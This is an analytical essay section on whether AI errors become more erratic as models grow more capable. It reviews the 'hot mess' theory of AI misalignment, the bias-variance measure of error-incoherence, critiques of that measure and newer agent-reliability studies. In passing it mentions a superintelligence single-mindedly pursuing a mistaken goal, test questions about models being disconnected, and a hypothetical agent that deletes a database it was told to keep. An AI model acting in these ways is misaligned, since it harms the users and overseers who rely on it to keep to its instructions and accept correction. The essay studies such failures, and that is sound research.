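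Dividing the work among several agents can create new problems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations across six sets of tasks. The agents in a team worked independently, had a central coordinator, coordinated without one, or used a hybrid approach. The researchers standardized the tools, instructions and computing resources so that a team couldn't win simply by doing more computation. A team's success depended on how well its form of coordination suited the task, and a poor match made performance worse. For example, four agents can look up prices from four suppliers at the same time, but they will get in each other's way if every step of the job depends on the one before.

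The same study found that average performance improved with the underlying model's general ability, both for single agents and for all four kinds of team. If the trade-off claim were right, a more able model would at some point make a worse coordinator, or a worse solitary worker on a long job. The averages showed no sign of this, though a general ability score can't show whether attention control improved along with everything else.

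Larger teams also use more resources. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) counted the tokens that teams of different sizes used to develop applications. The average per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose again in larger teams, as coordination came to dominate. This extra token use comes on top of Amdahl's limit on how much faster a team can get. But token counts don't show whether a team stays on task, since a team of thirty could use far too many tokens on messages and still deliver what the client asked for.

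With aids like these, a job no longer has to fit into one context window, but its success depends on the quality of the notes, summaries and handovers. Attention still matters, because even excellent notes don't help an agent that fails to consult them. The aids may be enough for most purposes. People complete twenty-year projects with the help of diaries, filing cabinets and colleagues, and few could do so from memory.

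### How to separate focus from skill

An experiment could isolate attention control by extending Sinha and colleagues' method to realistic work. Researchers would divide a long job, such as updating a large program, into 100 steps. For each step, they would start a new copy of the model and give it the goal and a correct record of the work so far. Because each copy would have only one step to do and nothing to remember, the copies' success rate would measure skill. The researchers would then have a single copy do all 100 steps in one continuous run.

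Suppose the new copies get 99.5% of the steps right. A model that stayed as accurate as the new copies throughout, and couldn't repair mistakes, would complete the whole job 61% of the time. If it actually completed the job only 30% of the time, something about the long run would be preventing about half of the expected successes.

Further versions could show what that is. In one, the researchers would correct the record after every mistake, to see how much of the loss came from self-conditioning. In another, they would repeat the goal every ten steps. If that raised the success rate from 30% to 55%, most of the loss would have come from the model failing to keep its goal active. They could also add interesting but irrelevant material, such as a puzzling bug in a part of the program that the model has no reason to touch. A model that can fix the bug but leaves it alone has good attention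 control.

To test the trade-off claim, researchers would repeat the experiment with weaker and stronger models. Stronger models would need harder steps, so that every model started from the same 99.5%. If the stronger models then fell further in the continuous run, or needed more reminders, that would support the claim, even if their time horizons were longer. Each model should also do the job with and without its usual notes and summaries, because a model might compensate for poor attention control by taking good notes.

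The drawback of supplying the steps is that the model never has to decide what to do next. An agent on a real project may drift because it keeps finding new subtasks that seem worthwhile, and a fixed list prevents that. To study this, researchers would have to let the agent make its own plan and ask people to judge whether each action served the goal. The judges would sometimes disagree, since a detour that looks like a distraction may later turn out to have saved the project.

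## Whether errors become more erratic as systems become more capable

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) has proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. This "hot mess theory of intelligence" is close to the trade-off claim.

He was responding to a common worry that a superintelligence might pursue a mistaken goal so single-mindedly that it covers the Earth in paperclip factories. He notes that people are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their goals conflict, change over time and often lead them to undermine themselves. When language models misbehave, they rarely seem to be pursuing some other goal. Slightly rewording a prompt often changes what they do.

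Sohl-Dickstein also gives a theoretical reason. Acting only in pursuit of one goal is a strict constraint, and he expects it to be harder for more intelligent systems to satisfy because they are more complex. This resembles the assumption that the demand for attention control outgrows the supply. He treats his explanation as a hypothesis and has tried to test it, first with a survey and later with experiments on AI systems.

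### A survey of intelligence and coherence

For the survey, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organizations. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell the participants his hypothesis.

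He asked the coherence group the same question in three ways. How well can we explain the entity's behavior as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function? How well does its behavior fit a self-consistent set of goals? And to what degree is the entity "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

One group ranked living things, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. In all three categories, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence. AI models also ranked far lower for coherence than living things of the same estimated intelligence.

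These rankings show what 11 people thought, which may differ from how the entities behave. The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results suggestive. He also says a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand less of what a crow does.

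Readers raised similar objections when the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. One thought that people were calling an entity coherent when a simple description of it worked well. An oak tree is easy to describe, but an oak in a box with a lever that dispenses water won't pull the lever when it's dry. Another compared a person who runs the heater with a window open to a thermostat that does the same. We call the person disorganized because they could have closed the window, but we don't expect the thermostat to close it.

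The way people chose the organizations for the list could also have produced the pattern. People tend to think of well-known organizations, and an organization can become well known by being either very clever or very well run. Among well-known organizations, the two qualities may seem to conflict even if they don't in general.

Some of the rankings probably reflect real differences in coherence. A commenter on a later critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, agrees that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it can do far more. But this kind of coherence, having consistent aims, is different from attention control, which is staying on a task. Surgeons at a large hospital finish the operations they start even though the hospital has hundreds of aims, some of which conflict, while a person with one lifelong ambition may be unable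 to keep their attention on a meeting about it.

Even if the theory is true, it also gives little support to the strong claim. Sohl-Dickstein points out that an entity's effective ability is roughly its total ability times the fraction it applies coherently. A mind with 100 units of ability that applied half of them coherently would apply 50 units to its goals. A mind with 1,000 units that applied only a fifth coherently would be less coherent, but it would apply 200. A LessWrong reader similarly notes that people may be much less coherent than amoebas, but they kill huge numbers of them by pouring bleach down the drain.

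### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, replaced opinions with measurements. They had AI models attempt each task many times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. For example, a clock that is always ten minutes slow has bias, while one that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow but right on average has only variance.

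Their main measure is error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / error

The share of a model's error that comes from variance is 0% if the model makes the same mistake every time and 100% if its mistakes show no consistent tendency. For a set of questions, this share is the sum of the variance on each question divided by the total error.

Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and A is right. A model picks A in 60% of its attempts and B in 40%. We can write each answer as two numbers, with 1 for the option the model picks and 0 for the other. We can then measure error as the sum of the squared differences from the right answer. A right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2, so the average error is 0.8.

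The model's average answer is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which differs from the right answer by 0.4 on each option. Bias² is therefore 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The other 0.48 of the error is variance, so error-incoherence is 60%. A model that always picked B would have a much larger error of 2, but its error-incoherence would be zero.

This measure of error is called the Brier score. Hägele and colleagues used a version based on logarithms for their main multiple-choice results and report that both versions gave similar patterns.

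Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They also used SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes reported problems in real software, and scored each attempt by which of the software's tests it passed.

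They collected at least 30 attempts per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt and made three attempts with each. Some of the variance on these tasks may therefore come from the samples, which shouldn't change the right answer. A model that changes its answer because of the samples is arguably distractible, but the overall score doesn't distinguish this from ordinary randomness.

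### Longer reasoning and more erratic errors

Hägele and colleagues' most consistent finding is that error-incoherence rises as a model reasons for longer or takes more actions. This held for every type of task they tested.

Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median amount of reasoning, and the attempts at each SWE-bench task at the median number of actions. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more erratic.

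Longer attempts may vary more even if the model's attention doesn't wander, because a question may have only one or two wrong answers that a model can reach by a short, plausible argument and many more that it can reach by a long one. Similarly, there are many more places you can end up by mistake when following directions with twenty turns than with two, however carefully you follow them.

Long reasoning may also be a symptom of an earlier mistake, so it's more informative to set the amount of reasoning in advance. Hägele and colleagues did this on GPQA, though without adding distractions. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning weakened a model's focus, larger budgets should have made its errors more erratic. When a model reasons for unusually long without being set to, it has probably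 run into difficulty on that particular attempt.

### How the measure can rise while a model improves

The trade-off claim is about capability, so comparing smaller and larger models matters more here than comparing short and long reasoning. Hägele and colleagues gave MMLU questions to Qwen3 models of different sizes, with up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough guide to difficulty.

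As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. The pattern was broadly similar on GPQA and in two other families of models, Gemma3 and Llama3, except that Llama3's errors on the hardest MMLU questions didn't become more erratic.

Even a clear rise in the share of error due to variance wouldn't show that the larger models were less steady. Suppose an older model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a newer one has 0.02 and 0.03. Variance's share of the error rises from 25% to 60%, although the variance itself falls.

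| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence | Error after averaging ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% | 0.31 |
| Newer | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.023 |

Error-incoherence more than doubles only because bias falls faster than variance. The newer model makes far fewer errors, and its answers vary less. Something similar seems to have happened with Qwen3. On the hardest questions, bias and variance were both lower in larger models, but variance fell more slowly. Hägele and colleagues confirm in their summary of the work that both drop as models grow.

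The last column of the table shows why erratic errors can be easier to deal with than consistent ones. If we average E independent attempts, the error becomes

bias² + variance / E

Averaging ten attempts removes more than half of the newer model's error but less than a quarter of the older model's. Hägele and colleagues tested averaging with o4-mini on GPQA, using up to 32 attempts, and variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, as expected. They caution that averaging is often impractical when an AI system acts in the world. An action such as cutting a wire can't be repeated and averaged, although you can ask a model ten times which wire to cut and use its most common answer.

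### A task with nothing to forget

Hägele and colleagues found their clearest increase with size in a toy task. They trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function by taking many short steps downhill. They then let each network take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points and compared its final positions with the true lowest point.

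The larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew, so error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. The smallest networks varied less partly because they got stuck early, which made it easy to predict where they would end up.

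The toy task is a useful check on what error-incoherence means, because limited attention could hardly affect performance on it. At each step the network is given only its current position and computes the next move, so it has no instruction to remember, no irrelevant information to ignore and no earlier mistakes to imitate. Its error-incoherence still rose over the steps, probably because small errors in direction accumulated. A similar rise in an agent doing a long job would therefore not be enough to show that it had lost its focus.

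### What the critics object to

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that the paper shifts between the technical meaning of "incoherent" and the ordinary one, in which an incoherent agent is confused and can't pursue a goal. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would almost never make a mistake, but its error-incoherence would be at least 99.9%. By the same measure, a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

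A commenter on the post adds that variety is sometimes the best policy. A good poker player has to bluff unpredictably, and a writer who asks a model for ten story ideas doesn't want the same one ten times. If researchers treated one choice as the right answer, they would count this useful variety as error.

One of the researchers largely accepted the point about language. He said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that the study didn't measure other kinds of coherence, such as how few errors a model makes. Hägele and colleagues later revised their summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

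That summary still contains the example closest to an attention deficit, in which an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. The example illustrates an erratic failure, but none of the experiments were designed to test whether models abandon a job for something more interesting.

The logarithmic version of the measure has a further problem, according to *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026). When a model answers with a single letter and its most common answer is right, the bias term vanishes and all of the error counts as variance. For a set of questions, error-incoherence is then roughly

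attempts that differ from the model's most common answer / attempts that are wrong

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. Its error-incoherence is about 67% (40/60). If it improves to being right 60% of the time, its error-incoherence rises to 100% (40/40). But it is no more erratic than before, because in both cases 40% of its attempts differ from its usual answer.

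This flaw probably doesn't explain all of Hägele and colleagues' results, because they found similar patterns with the Brier score and, in their main results for Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models, asked for the probability of each option instead of a single letter. But the flaw is another reason not to treat a rising score as a sign of declining control.

Mistakes in the answer key could instead lower the error-incoherence score, and Hägele and colleagues assume there are none. If a key wrongly lists Sydney as the capital of Australia, an excellent model will say Canberra every time, and the measure will count this as a consistent error. As models improve, such questions could make up a larger share of their remaining errors, which might partly explain why error-incoherence decreases on easy questions.

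### Which trend to extend

RobertM also argues that we can learn almost nothing about a superintelligence from experiments on small models. Sohl-Dickstein, who wrote in 2023 that fears about AI should rest on things people can measure, defends the new study on the same grounds. Trends found in toy systems have often held for much larger ones, so he expects measured relationships between kinds of error to predict a superintelligence's mistakes better than thought experiments do.

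This is a good reason to measure, but the forecast depends on which trend we extend. If total error keeps falling, a superintelligence would rarely fail. Its remaining failures would be mostly erratic if the erratic share of errors on hard questions also keeps growing. Both forecasts can be true, and neither implies that the system would have trouble finishing its work.

Sohl-Dickstein accepts that models will get better at pursuing the goals developers train them for, but he asks what their remaining failures will look like. He argues that AI companies are working hard to reduce total error but are not trying to change what share of it comes from variance. So the steady growth in agents' time horizons doesn't refute him, because agents could fail less often while a larger share of their failures became erratic.

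He also thinks the evidence on size supports him on balance, because more intelligent systems' errors were more erratic in two of the three settings the study compares. But those two are the survey of opinions and the toy task. The third setting tested language models on real questions and gave mixed results, and it should count for much more than the other two in judging the trade-off claim.

### Failures in newer systems

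Hägele and colleagues tested models that were available by the summer of 2025. Some newer studies have repeated tasks a few times to check whether the same failures recur. Their results suggest that the answer depends heavily on the task.

In *AgentLens* (2026), researchers ran a coding agent based on the model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 test cases. It passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. It therefore passed at least once on 16 of the 17 cases it ever failed. But the researchers chose this model because it was good enough to complete many of the tasks and inconsistent enough to show variation, so we can't assume that stronger or weaker models would behave similarly.

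*CausalDS* (2026) reports three runs of data-science tasks. When an agent made a data-science mistake, it made the same kind of mistake in all three runs 51.9% of the time. The figure was 35.6% for reasoning mistakes and 8.3% for problems with tools or running code. A total score for erratic error would combine all three kinds, even though a tool that stops responding has little to do with the agent's focus.

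Failures at following a path through an image were more consistent. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three times on images whose correct answer was a sequence of eight colors. When two runs by the same model both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence between 41.7% and 74.3% of the time, depending on the model. Keeping to one path while ignoring others is close to what people mean by attention, so these may be attention failures. A measure of erratic error would largely miss them, just as it would largely miss the error of always reading the word in the Stroop task.

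*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) provides better evidence that some erratic failures involve drift. Researchers ran agents three times on long tasks and measured how closely each run followed a standard path to the solution. The runs differed most in this measure on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, less on tasks it always failed, and least on tasks it always completed. The differences were modest, and an agent may leave the standard path because it is unsure what to do, not because it has forgotten its goal. But this is roughly the pattern we would expect if occasional lapses caused many of the mixed results.

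None of these findings shows whether more capable models are more erratic. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, come closer, because they tested 15 models released over 24 months. If a model completes a task a fraction p of the time, they define its outcome consistency on that task as

(2p − 1)²

This equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the variance of a result that is either success or failure. So their measure depends on the absolute amount of variance, not on its share of the error as error-incoherence does.

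Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. This gives reason to doubt that erratic failures will disappear as models get smarter, but it doesn't support the trade-off claim, which requires reliability to get worse. Their overall score also combines consistency with other qualities, such as how well a model handles reworded instructions and how accurately it judges its own chance of success, so a nearly flat score could hide a larger change in one of them.

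### When an erratic error is a lapse of attention

Erratic errors are weak evidence of an attention deficit, because a model can fail inconsistently for at least three reasons. A crucial instruction that it read early on may no longer influence it when it has to act. It may never look for information that it needs and could easily find. Or it may have all the relevant information and still make a poor choice, perhaps because two of its instructions conflict.

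Suppose an agent deletes a customer database that its instructions told it to keep. If it followed that instruction at the start of the job but not three hours later, its attention probably lapsed. If the instruction was in a file it never opened, it failed to investigate. If it weighed the instruction against an order to free up disk space and chose wrongly, its judgment was poor. In each case it might delete the database on one attempt and keep it on the next, so we couldn't identify the cause from the variance alone.

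Reminding the agent of the warning just before it acts can help researchers tell these cases apart. If the agent still deletes the database, poor judgment is the more likely cause. If it leaves the database alone, researchers would still need to check which files it had read, because the reminder would also help an agent that had never seen the warning.

Ignorance can cause erratic errors too. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Kazakhstan may guess a different city each time you ask, and concentrating harder won't help. On hard questions like those in GPQA, some of the variance probably comes from this kind of guessing.

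To test the trade-off claim, researchers should compare absolute variance across model generations on tasks of fixed difficulty. Even the oldest model should almost always complete a short, uncluttered version of each task, so that lack of knowledge can't explain much of the variance. Each model would attempt a long version of every task at least 30 times. The figures below are invented and assume, for simplicity, that a given model's chance of success is the same on every task.

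| Model | Success on short tasks | Success on long tasks | Variance on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 99% | 90% | 0.09 |
| Newer model, if control improves | 99% | 97% | 0.03 |
| Newer model, if control gets worse | 99% | 80% | 0.16 |

On a pass-or-fail task, the variance in a model's results is highest when it succeeds half the time. Variance falls as success becomes rarer, and a model that failed every long task would have none. Researchers therefore have to report the success rate alongside the variance, or they might mistake a model that always fails for a reliable one.

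If newer models varied more and succeeded less often, and a reminder of the goal removed most of the difference, that would be good evidence for the trade-off claim. If the reminder had no effect, the newer models might instead be making small slips that add up over a long task, as the networks in the toy task probably did.
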